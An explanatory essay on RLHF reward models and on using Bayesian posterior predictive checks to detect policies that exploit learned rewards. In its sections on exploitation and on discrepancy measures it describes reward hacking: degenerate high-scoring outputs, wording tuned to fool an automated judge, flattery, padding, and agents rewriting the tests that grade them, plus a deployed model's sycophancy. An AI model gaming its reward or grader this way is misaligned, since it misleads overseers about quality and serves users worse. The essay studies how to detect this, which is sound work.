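# Using Bayesian model criticism to catch policies that exploit learned rewards

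## Learned rewards, policies that exploit them, and Bayesian models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks that nobody can capture in a formula, such as writing a helpful answer. People compare pairs of outputs, and a statistical model called the reward model learns from their choices to score any output. An optimizer then adjusts the system being trained, called the policy, so that it earns high scores. Reward models contain errors, and a policy can raise its score by producing outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Statisticians have long looked for faults in fitted models, a practice that Bayesian statisticians call model criticism. Their tools apply, at least in principle, to reward models, because these are also fitted to data.

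### From a preference pair to a policy

Suppose an annotator reads two answers to a prompt asking for an example of a company that gives back to its community. Answer A names a firm and describes its food-bank program, while answer B makes general remarks about corporate responsibility. The annotator prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair, and a training set contains thousands of these pairs.

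The usual reward model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and output $y$. The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the labels. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

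$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training minimizes the average of the following loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,\text{chosen}) - r_\theta(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

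If the untrained model scores A one point below B, it gives the annotator's choice of A a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Gradient steps then raise A's score relative to B's. Once A scores two points above B, the loss is 0.13 and this pair has little further influence on training.

The finished reward model can score outputs that no person has read, and developers use it in two main ways. One is best-of-n selection, in which they draw $n$ outputs from the policy and keep the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's weights. Researchers measure how far this selection moves the output distribution from the policy's original distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They usually compute it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) for a thousand draws. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*,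 points out that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. Its usual objective includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The ideal solution multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales. If the reward model overrates an output by three points, that output's relative weight is about 20 times too large at $\lambda = 1$ and about 400 times too large at $\lambda = 0.5$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this distortion, but it weakens the response to real quality in the same way, because the objective doesn't distinguish accurate rewards from inflated ones.

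### What exploitation looks like

The prompt about the generous company comes from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* by Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024). They trained a policy for a long time against a small reward model, and the policy's answer to this prompt decayed into strings such as "quality and quality and quality". The learned reward for the answer was 7.1, but a larger reward model, used as the trusted measure, gave it −0.9.

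Researchers call such a trusted measure the gold reward. For a whole policy, Wahi defines the gap as expected learned reward minus expected gold reward:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{gold}}]$$

A large gap between the learned reward and the gold reward can be harmless. If the learned reward is higher by the same constant everywhere, both rank all outputs identically, and optimizing the learned reward does no harm. Growth in the gap relative to the starting policy is a better sign of exploitation, provided the two rewards share a scale. A policy exploits the learned reward when it raises that reward through the reward model's errors, without a matching gain in what people want.

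A policy can exploit a learned reward without any fall in gold reward. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted words that an automated judge tended to reward. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers subtler forms of exploitation, including padding, flattery of the user, invented chains of reasoning and, in systems that use software tools, rewriting the tests that grade them.

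### The rise and fall of gold reward

Human judgments cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so most experiments use a second model as the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the design that later work has followed. It used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

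Learned reward kept climbing. Gold reward climbed with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast exploitation reduces that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. It has infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs with up to 1,000 draws,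 then tested it successfully at up to 60,000, so it predicted new results as well as fitting the earlier ones.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage. In these runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the policy stop sooner on the curve of gold reward against distance but did not improve the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

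They also worked out what the simplest kind of error would do. Let the learned reward equal the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected gold reward of an output rises with its learned reward, only more slowly, by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in score is real. Noise of this sort inflates the score but cannot make gold reward fall. Since gold reward did fall, the reward models must have had other kinds of error, or noise with a very different distribution.

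Human annotators would probably have done worse than the gold model. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues say that the synthetic design gives only a lower bound on the problem and leaves out any mismatch between what annotators mark as better and what they actually want.

Over-optimization persists with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they searched for the highest achievable gold reward over values of $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a formula that explained 95% to 99% of the variation across their settings (for the smallest reward models, the plain logarithm fitted about as well).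 Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as much data makes the gain about 40% larger. They tested best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-penalized optimization, but did not train policies by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did, and most of its five baseline methods still over-optimized, as measured by a gold model built on Llama 3 8B.

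Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold model. A developer with only human preference data cannot do that, and sees the learned reward rise both before and after the peak.

### A distribution over reward functions

Ordinary training produces one reward function, the one that makes the observed labels most probable. Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over reward functions, and it needs two ingredients. The prior $p(\theta)$ states how plausible each setting of the reward model's weights is before anyone looks at the labels. The likelihood is the probability of the labels under a given setting, which here is a product of Bradley–Terry terms. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution that takes the labels $D$ into account:

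$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,\text{chosen}_i) - r_\theta(x_i,\text{rejected}_i)\big)$$

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network. Yang and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior centered on zero and the Laplace approximation, which finds the weights at which the posterior peaks, measures how sharply it curves there, and replaces it with a normal distribution of the same curvature. The flatter the peak, the more settings of the weights explain the labels about equally well. Every output then has a mean reward, equal to the ordinary reward model's score, and a variance.

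To save computation, they apply the method only to a small set of added weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) goes further, covering only the final layer, about 512 parameters, and freezing the rest of the network. Its posterior captures uncertainty about how to weight the network's features, but not about whether they are the right features.

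A posterior over weights also yields predictions about labels. The posterior predictive distribution averages the model's predictions over the posterior:

$$p(D^{\text{rep}} \mid D) = \int p(D^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

To simulate a label for a single pair, A and B, we draw a reward function from the posterior, compute the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, and draw a label with that probability. If A leads B by exactly two points in every draw, A wins 88% of the time. If the lead averages two points with a standard deviation of three, A wins only about 72% of the time, because uncertainty about the lead moves the predicted probability toward 50%. Repeating these steps for every pair in the training set produces replicated data, a set of artificial labels for the same inputs as the real ones.

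### Noise, scarcity and the wrong model

A toy reward model helps to distinguish the ways a learned reward can go wrong. Its only feature is length, and the reward is $\theta$ times the answer's length in hundreds of words. The training pairs contain answers of 100 to 500 words, the two answers in a pair always differ by 100 words, and annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time. The best estimate of $\theta$ is then 1.

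The annotators chose the shorter answer in 27% of the pairs. If they did so through inattention or passing mood, those choices are label noise, which no reward function can predict but which averages out over many pairs. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model. Although 33.6% of these labels differed from the noiseless ones, peak gold reward still followed nearly the same growth curve.

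Scarce data leaves $\theta$ uncertain. When the model compares a 2,000-word answer with a 100-word answer, it predicts that the long one leads by 19 points. With a weak prior and 100 training pairs, the posterior standard deviation of that lead is about 4.3. It falls to 0.43 with 10,000 pairs and to 0.04 with a million. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty from scarce data epistemic and uncertainty from noise aleatoric; *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews several designs that represent the two separately.

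But suppose that people like length only up to about 500 words and find a 2,000-word answer to a simple question exasperating. No value of $\theta$ expresses that. The toy model is misspecified, meaning that none of the reward functions it can represent, combined with its assumptions about labels, matches how the data arose. More pairs of the same kind would tighten the posterior around a 19-point lead that does not exist. A posterior's spread measures how much the reward functions the model can represent disagree, given the labels, so it reflects scarcity of data well but can miss misspecification entirely.

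Real reward models have far more than one feature, but there is little reason to think they avoid the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters usually choose a gold model much larger than the learned one to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Assumptions about labels can also fail. Gao and colleagues' labels always favored the output with the higher gold reward, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives the lower-reward output some chance of winning, so they had to rescale the learned rewards before comparing them with the gold rewards.

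### Model criticism

Statisticians are used to misspecification and assume it from the start. In *Comment*, Gelman (2007) says that the analyst knows in advance that the model is wrong, and checks it to learn how it differs from the data. This aim differs from deciding whether to accept or reject a model, and it suits reward models because nobody believes they are exact.

The idea goes back to the statistician George Box, who in 1980 proposed alternating between criticizing a model and improving it. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) summarizes "Box's loop" as building a model, fitting it, criticizing it and repeating. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) argued that Bayesians should also use frequency calculations, rather than only specify one model and apply Bayes's theorem. In *Bayesian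 workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) placed inference between building a model and checking and improving it. They expect an analyst to fit a series of models, some of them poor in retrospect. In 2026 the same group, with further co-authors, expanded the approach into a book, *Bayesian Workflow*.

Checking has to be a separate step because inference compares the candidate reward functions only with one another. If all of them are bad, the posterior still adds up to one and still has a peak. Box and others argued that the posterior alone cannot reveal a lack of fit, so criticism should use predictive distributions. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) accepts this for the usual posterior over parameters but proposes an enlarged posterior that can reveal a lack of fit. The most common check is still the one *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian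 statistics* (2010) recommends: simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look like a typical result. Analysts often do this by eye or summarize the comparison in a predictive p-value.

In the toy case such a check could work. Given a few hundred labeled pairs that include 2,000-word answers, the replicated labels would favor the long answer nearly every time and the real labels would not. But optimizing a policy against the learned reward leads it to produce high-reward outputs that the original annotators never saw. Developers already have other ways to detect this, including measuring disagreement between separately trained reward models and flagging outputs unlike the training data. It is not yet known whether Bayesian model criticism can detect a policy that exploits a learned reward, or whether it can do so when those methods miss it.

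## How a posterior predictive check tests a reward model

A posterior predictive check compares people's labels with labels simulated from the fitted reward model. The analyst picks a feature of the labels, such as how often people preferred the longer answer, and checks whether the simulated labels reproduce it. If they don't, the model is wrong about that feature. The check needs a posterior to draw reward functions from, a set of labeled pairs, and a discrepancy measure, which turns a set of labels into a single number.

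### The algorithm

Write $y$ for the real labels on $n$ pairs, with $y_i = 1$ if people preferred output A in pair $i$ and $y_i = 0$ if they preferred B. One round of the check has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function $\theta_r$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a label for each of the $n$ pairs under $\theta_r$, which gives one replicated data set, $y^{\text{rep}}_r$.
3. Compute the discrepancy $d$ on the replicated labels and on the real ones.
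4. Record whether the replicated value is at least as large as the real value.

After $R$ rounds, the posterior predictive p-value is the fraction in which it was:

$$p = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d(y^{\text{rep}}_r,\theta_r) \ge d(y,\theta_r)\,\big]$$

A p-value near zero means the real labels have a larger discrepancy than almost any the model produces, and a p-value near one means they have a smaller discrepancy than almost any it produces. Both indicate a misfit.

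Some discrepancies, like the share of wins for the longer answer, depend only on the labels. Others also depend on the reward function, an extension that Gelman, Meng and Stern introduced in 1996. An example is the average squared error of the labels, scaled by the variance that the model predicts for each:

$$d(y,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big(y_i - P_i(\theta)\big)^2}{P_i(\theta)\,\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)}$$

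Here $P_i(\theta)$ is the probability that A wins pair $i$. Within a round, the real and replicated labels face the same reward function.

The result depends heavily on the choice of discrepancy. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, fits a Poisson distribution to simulated counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. A Poisson distribution's variance must equal its mean, so the fitted model's standard deviation is only about 2.2. The check reveals no problem when the discrepancy is the mean, giving a p-value of 0.49. When the discrepancy is the standard deviation, the p-value is zero because no replicated data set has a standard deviation close to that of the original data. The Poisson model has a single parameter, which fitting adjusts to match the mean, so a check on the mean was unlikely to fail.

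### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labeled pairs that the reward model wasn't trained on. The model predicts that people chose the longer answer in 55% of the pairs, but they actually chose it in 61%.

If each label were an independent draw with a 55% chance, the share would vary between replicated data sets with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

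or about 1.6 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is then about 3.8 standard deviations. Roughly 7 replicated data sets in 100,000 would reach 61%, so a run of 1,000 rounds would probably return a p-value of exactly zero.

In real data, the model's probability for the longer answer varies from pair to pair. If it were 90% in half of the pairs and 20% in the other half, the average would still be 55%, but the standard deviation would fall to 1.1 points. The simulation accounts for this because it draws each label using that pair's probability. But it draws the labels independently, and real labels may depend on one another. If one annotator with a strong taste for detail labeled 300 of the pairs, the real share could vary much more than the replicated shares do, and the p-value would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

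Uncertainty about the reward function widens the reference distribution, meaning the spread of replicated values to which the analyst compares the real one. Each round uses a different draw from the posterior, and these draws disagree about the predicted share. Their variance adds to the sampling variance:

| Posterior spread of the predicted share | Total standard deviation | Gap of 6 points, in standard deviations | Approximate p-value |
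|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.6 points | 3.8 | 0.00007 |
| 1 point | 1.9 points | 3.2 | 0.0006 |
| 2 points | 2.5 points | 2.4 | 0.009 |
| 3 points | 3.4 points | 1.8 | 0.04 |

Adding held-out pairs reduces only the sampling part of the spread. With a posterior spread of 3 points, going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 raises the gap from 1.8 to only 2.0 standard deviations. Narrowing the posterior takes more training data. In the toy length model of the previous section, the posterior spread of the predicted share is about 4.4 points after 100 training pairs and 0.4 points after 10,000, so posterior uncertainty may widen the predictive distribution only slightly for preference data sets of the usual size. An approximate posterior can also be too narrow, for instance if it covers only the final layer of a network, and the check will then reject too readily.

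The direction of the gap also matters. Here people liked long answers more than the reward model predicted, so the model undervalues length and a policy could not exploit this error by padding its answers. If people had chosen the longer answer only 49% of the time, the gap would have been just as large, but the model would have overvalued length and a policy could have exploited the error by padding.

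### Using the same labels twice

If the analyst runs the check on the training pairs instead, they use the same labels to fit the posterior that generates the replicated labels and to judge those replicated labels.

The toy length model, in which annotators chose the longer answer 73% of the time, shows what goes wrong. Let A be the longer answer in every pair. Maximum-likelihood training stops where the derivative of the loss is zero, which in this case means

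$$\sum_i \big(y_i - P_i(\theta)\big) = 0.$$

The predicted share of wins for the longer answer therefore equals the observed share exactly. Replicated shares scatter evenly around 73%, and the p-value is near one half whatever the annotators' reasons were. A similar condition holds for every feature that feeds into the final linear layer of a full reward model, if training has converged and the weights aren't penalized. Real training runs meet those conditions only roughly, so the match is approximate.

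In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (2019), Moran, Blei and Ranganath work through a similar case. They fit a normal distribution with known variance and use the mean of the data as the discrepancy. The posterior settles around that mean, so the p-value tends to one half as the data accumulate, even when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values no normal distribution would produce.

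A p-value is calibrated if, when the model is right, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. Rejecting the model when the p-value is below 0.05 then raises a false alarm 5% of the time. When p-values bunch near one half, the threshold no longer matches the false alarm rate, and a value of 0.2 may be stronger evidence of a fault than it looks. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) call p-values from re-used data conservative, meaning that tests based on them reject a correct model less often than the stated rate.

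A network that memorizes its labels makes the problem worse. Suppose a large reward model gives each of its training labels a probability of 0.999. The replicated labels then differ from the real ones in about one pair per thousand, so almost any summary of the labels, whether it concerns length, flattery or formatting, is the same in both sets. Discrepancies based on the likelihood are an exception, because the real labels fit the model better than the replicated ones do, which pushes the p-value toward one. That reveals overfitting, but a developer can detect it more easily by comparing the training loss with the validation loss.

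One can calibrate the p-values afterwards by computing the same p-value on many simulated data sets and seeing where the real one falls among them. But Moran and colleagues show that in the normal example the calibrated p-value has no power, because it is spread evenly between zero and one whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

### Holding labels back

The simplest repair is to fit the reward model on one set of labels and check it on another. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. With $y^{\text{obs}}$ for the training labels and $y^{\text{new}}$ for the held-out ones, its p-value is

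$$p_{\text{holdout}} = \Pr\big(d(y^{\text{rep}},\theta) \ge d(y^{\text{new}},\theta) \,\big|\, y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\big).$$

For a reward model, the analyst has to simulate the replicated labels for the held-out pairs, since the training pairs contain different outputs.

The normal example, with $n$ training points and $n$ new ones, shows why this works. If the model is right and the prior is weak, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The check allows for the same spread, so the p-value is calibrated. If the data come from a Cauchy distribution, the typical difference stays the same size as $n$ grows while the allowed spread shrinks, so the check eventually rejects the model with near certainty.

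Moran and colleagues proved that the holdout check is calibrated for large samples when the discrepancy is approximately normal, as an average over many independent labels is. Their proof relies on standard regularity conditions, which a network with billions of weights probably does not meet. Their experiment closest to a memorizing network was a ridge regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, which overfitted under a loose prior. The ordinary check and two recalibrated versions passed the overfitted model, but the holdout check rejected it. The same contrast appeared when they fitted a topic model to *New York Times* articles. These models are far smaller than a reward model, but the ordinary check has the same flaw there, because it compares a model's predictions with the labels the model was fitted to.

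Li and Huggins independently developed the same check in 2022 and called it the split predictive check. According to Moran and colleagues, Li and Huggins proved that with enough data it detects moderate to major misspecification with near certainty, and they also proposed a version that combines p-values from several splits.

Splitting the data leaves fewer labels for fitting the model, and a small check has little power. With 100 held-out pairs instead of 1,000, the 6-point gap in the worked example is only 1.2 standard deviations. The p-value also depends on how the pairs are split. Repeating the split reduces that dependence, but each repetition requires fitting the model again. For reward models, holding out data is often only a small drawback because developers set aside validation pairs anyway. They do have to keep pairs that share a prompt on the same side of the split, and a validation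 set already used to choose training settings is not fully independent of the model. Liu and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem in seismology, where measurements depend so strongly on one another that a suitable held-out set is difficult to construct.

Some newer methods avoid splitting the data. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* describes one that uses all the data and a single posterior. It treats each label as the result of a random number between zero and one. If A wins with probability 0.88, for example, any number below 0.88 produces a win for A. The analyst draws a number from the range that would have produced the real label. If the model is right, these numbers are evenly spread and unrelated to anything else about the pair, so a correlation with answer length would indicate a fault. This guarantee assumes an exact posterior, but reward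 models have only approximate ones.

Liu and colleagues instead compare the ordinary posterior with an alternative distribution over parameters, fitted so that its averaged predictions match the data as well as possible. The two give similar predictions in large samples if the model is right, but usually differ if it is wrong. Their formal test is too slow for a large reward model because it refits the model to many simulated data sets, which they say is practical only for models that are quick to simulate and fit.

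### New outputs have no labels

A reward model predicts labels for given pairs of outputs. It doesn't model how the outputs are generated, so replicated datasets always keep the real pairs, and only the labels are simulated. The Stan guide makes the same point about regression in general, which has no generative model for the predictors, so the analyst must read them in from the actual data.

The check is limited during policy training because nobody has judged the policy's outputs. The developer can simulate labels for these outputs from the reward model but has no real labels to compare them with. Held-out pairs from the original data set can't replace the missing labels, because the holdout check assumes that new data come from the same population as the old. In the toy example, every training and validation answer has between 100 and 500 words, so a check on the validation pairs could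 pass even while the policy was writing 2,000-word answers.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model after pretraining, took its rewards from an existing open reward model and collected no new human labels. It plots the training reward, a reward-model score on separate prompts, and the average response length. These are useful to watch, and a sudden rise in length might well prompt a closer look. But both scores come from reward models, so there are no human judgments of the policy's outputs to run a predictive check on.

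A developer can avoid this by collecting new labels that weren't used to train the reward model. Suppose people compare 200 outputs of the current policy with outputs of the starting policy on the same prompts. The reward model predicts that the current policy wins 80% of the time, but people prefer it only 68% of the time. Under the model's prediction, the win rate over 200 comparisons has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The gap is more than four standard deviations, so the check clearly rejects the reward model. If the developer later adds these labels to the training data, the next check will need new ones.

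A rejection like this shows that the reward model overrates the current policy relative to the starting one. It does not show that training has made the policy worse, since people still prefer the new outputs two times in three. It also doesn't identify the cause, which might be exploitation, a change of annotators, or general overconfidence in the reward model.

The alternative is to model the outputs in the training data as well as the labels. The analyst could then generate replicated outputs from this model and compare them with the policy's current outputs, without new labels. But a policy that has really improved also writes differently from the training data, so this check can show that the outputs have changed but not whether people like them less.

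### Testing the Bradley–Terry assumption

The checks so far test the reward function and the Bradley–Terry model together. Statisticians have also developed tests for the Bradley–Terry assumption alone. Under this assumption, if A's reward is one point higher than B's, and B's is one point higher than C's, then A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, and A beats C 88% of the time. No set of rewards fits preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

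Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for such circles when comparisons have numerical results. They estimate a score $\hat\mu_i$ for each item and add up how far the average result $\bar{Y}_{ij}$ of each pairing lies from the difference in scores, weighted by the number of comparisons $n_{ij}$:

$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\big(\bar{Y}_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\big)^2$$

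In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pairing and two circular triples, this test detected the misfit 82% of the time. The classical test of Kendall and Smith, which counts circular triples, detected it 8% of the time. Singh and Davidov also applied their test to nine seasons of professional basketball and rejected the hypothesis of no circles at the 5% level in every season, though the teams that formed the circles changed considerably from year to year. They sketch a version for the Bradley–Terry model but consider it unsatisfactory because it ignores the fact that the labels are binary, and they leave better tests as an open problem.

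*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a direct test of whether win-or-lose data fit a Bradley–Terry model. One version sets its threshold much as a predictive check would, by simulating comparisons from many randomly chosen Bradley–Terry models and taking the 95th percentile of the test statistic. For one-day international cricket matches between eight teams from 1999 to 2017, the statistic exceeded the threshold over most of the time spans tested, which the paper attributes partly to home advantage. American football results fitted the model much better over a few seasons but failed the test over longer periods, probably because the teams' strengths changed.

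Preference labels could fail in similar ways. An annotator who favors the answer shown first creates something like home advantage, and changing the annotation guidelines halfway through a project is like a change in a team's strength. But the real data in both papers come from sport, so we can infer little from them about how often preference labels for language models violate the assumption.

Singh and Davidov prove that their tests for a fixed set of items can find a circle only if the data contain triples in which each item has been compared with both of the others. A typical preference data set has only two outputs per prompt, so it contains no such triples. If an annotator instead ranks several outputs at once, the pairs derived from that ranking cannot form a circle, even if the annotator's underlying preferences do. A developer could create suitable data by treating whole policies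 as the items, for instance by having people repeatedly compare several checkpoints from one training run with each other.

A test that finds no circular preferences has not established that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test by making intransitivity the null hypothesis, so a rejection is evidence that preferences are transitive. Weak transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Toyoda tested the method in simulations with 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair and left sparse data for later work.

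These tests are probably of secondary use for catching exploitation. Even if the people in the toy example had transitive preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the reward model would still overrate very long answers, because its error lies in the reward function.

### Predictive checks on language models

Statisticians have already run predictive checks on language models, though for a different purpose. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) used them to predict whether a given model could learn a given task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. They treated the model's answers as draws from a posterior predictive distribution, with the examples as the data.

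A language model gives no direct access to the posterior behind its predictive distribution. One solution is to have the model continue the list of examples with examples of its own. A long enough continuation effectively fixes one explanation of the task, so it can stand in for a draw from the posterior. The model then generates a replicated data set from the extended list. The discrepancy is the average negative log-probability per token, and the p-value is the fraction of rounds in which the replicated examples are at least as improbable as real held-out ones. This equals the ordinary posterior predictive p-value if the continuations are infinitely long and some technical conditions hold.

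Jesson and colleagues tried the method on Llama-2 7B, a small model by current standards. The model did well at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles, but was barely better than chance at matching medical questions and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The check used 20 rounds with ten generated examples each, and between 4 and 64 real examples in the prompt. With this discrepancy, the check separated the tasks the model could do from those it couldn't with better than 50% accuracy at every threshold they tried. That is a low bar, but it shows that a predictive check can work on a language model without an explicit posterior. The method might suit a language model that judges preference pairs from examples in its prompt, but they did not test one, and they too needed held-out examples with real answers.

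A limited literature search found no study that ran a posterior predictive check on a reward model while a policy trained against it. Work on evaluating reward models has mostly had other aims. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) computed 12 metrics for each reward model on human preferences and on questions with verifiable answers. They then ran RLHF with the reward models and collected human preferences on the resulting policies to find which metrics best predicted the policies' quality. The benchmark helps developers choose a reward model before training, but it does not track how well that model's predictions match human labels as the policy changes.

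## Choosing discrepancy measures that could reveal exploitation

A posterior predictive check finds only faults that affect its discrepancy measure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that none of its deployment tests specifically measured this tendency, known as sycophancy. More tests of other properties might not have revealed it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a report in which OpenAI blames too much weight on short-term preference signals during training.

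An analyst can start from known biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and toward answers in a particular position.

### Length, agreement and the highest scores

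Some discrepancies depend only on the labels and on visible features of the outputs. The average length advantage of the preferred output is one of these:

$$T_{\text{length}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2y_i-1)\big(\ell(A_i)-\ell(B_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is an output's length, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures in characters. This statistic accounts for the size of the difference in length, unlike the share of wins for the longer answer. Both require held-out pairs.

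For agreement, the analyst selects the set $M$ of pairs in which the user has stated a mistaken belief, one output endorses it and the other corrects it. If A is always the output that agrees, the statistic is its share of wins:

$$T_{\text{agree}}(y) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M} y_i$$

Someone has to decide which outputs agree with the user. That is easy when the user writes "I think the answer is Yes", but harder when an output agrees by leaving something out.

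Other discrepancies also use the reward function drawn in each round. A policy under optimization moves toward high scores, so errors there are especially worrying. Let A be the higher-scored output in each pair, and let $H_\theta$ be the pairs in which A ranks in the top tenth under reward function $\theta$. The discrepancy is the model's average overconfidence in those outputs:

$$d_{\text{top}}(y,\theta) = \frac{1}{|H_\theta|}\sum_{i\in H_\theta}\big(P_i(\theta)-y_i\big)$$

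Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the reward's baseline for each prompt. The ranking should therefore use an output's score minus the average score for its prompt, not its raw score.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out pairs fall in $H_\theta$. The model predicts that people choose the higher-scored output in 88% of these pairs, but they do so in only 76%. The predicted percentage has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the gap is about 3.7 standard deviations. If the model is exactly right about the other 900 pairs, where it predicts 70%, the gap over all 1,000 is only 1.2 points, less than one standard deviation. The model would therefore pass an overall check but fail one restricted to $H_\theta$. Even in the restricted check, the highest-scored held-out outputs may look nothing like those of a heavily optimized policy.

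### Why a good fit does not rule out exploitation

In the toy model, length is the only feature. Suppose annotators care only about useful facts, each worth one point of reward, and every 100 words of a training answer happen to contain one. A reward of one point per 100 words then gives every training pair the same probability as a reward of one point per fact. No discrepancy computed on these pairs, or on held-out pairs like them, can distinguish the two rewards.

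A policy can still exploit the model that rewards length. If it adds 300 words of padding to an answer, the learned reward rises by three points, and the model predicts that people will prefer the padded version 95% of the time. They would actually choose it about half the time, or less often if the padding annoyed them.

Pairs of answers matched on quality can distinguish the two reward functions. When two answers contain equally many useful facts but one is 100 words longer, the reward for facts predicts that the longer answer wins 50% of the time, and the reward for length predicts 73%. With 100 such pairs, the standard deviation of the win rate is about 4.4 points, so a 23-point gap would be easy to detect. The toy data contain no such pairs because length and the number of facts always increase together. Real data sets probably contain some, but finding them requires a separate measure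 of quality, such as a count of correct facts. The original preference labels can't serve as this measure because they might already reflect a preference for length.

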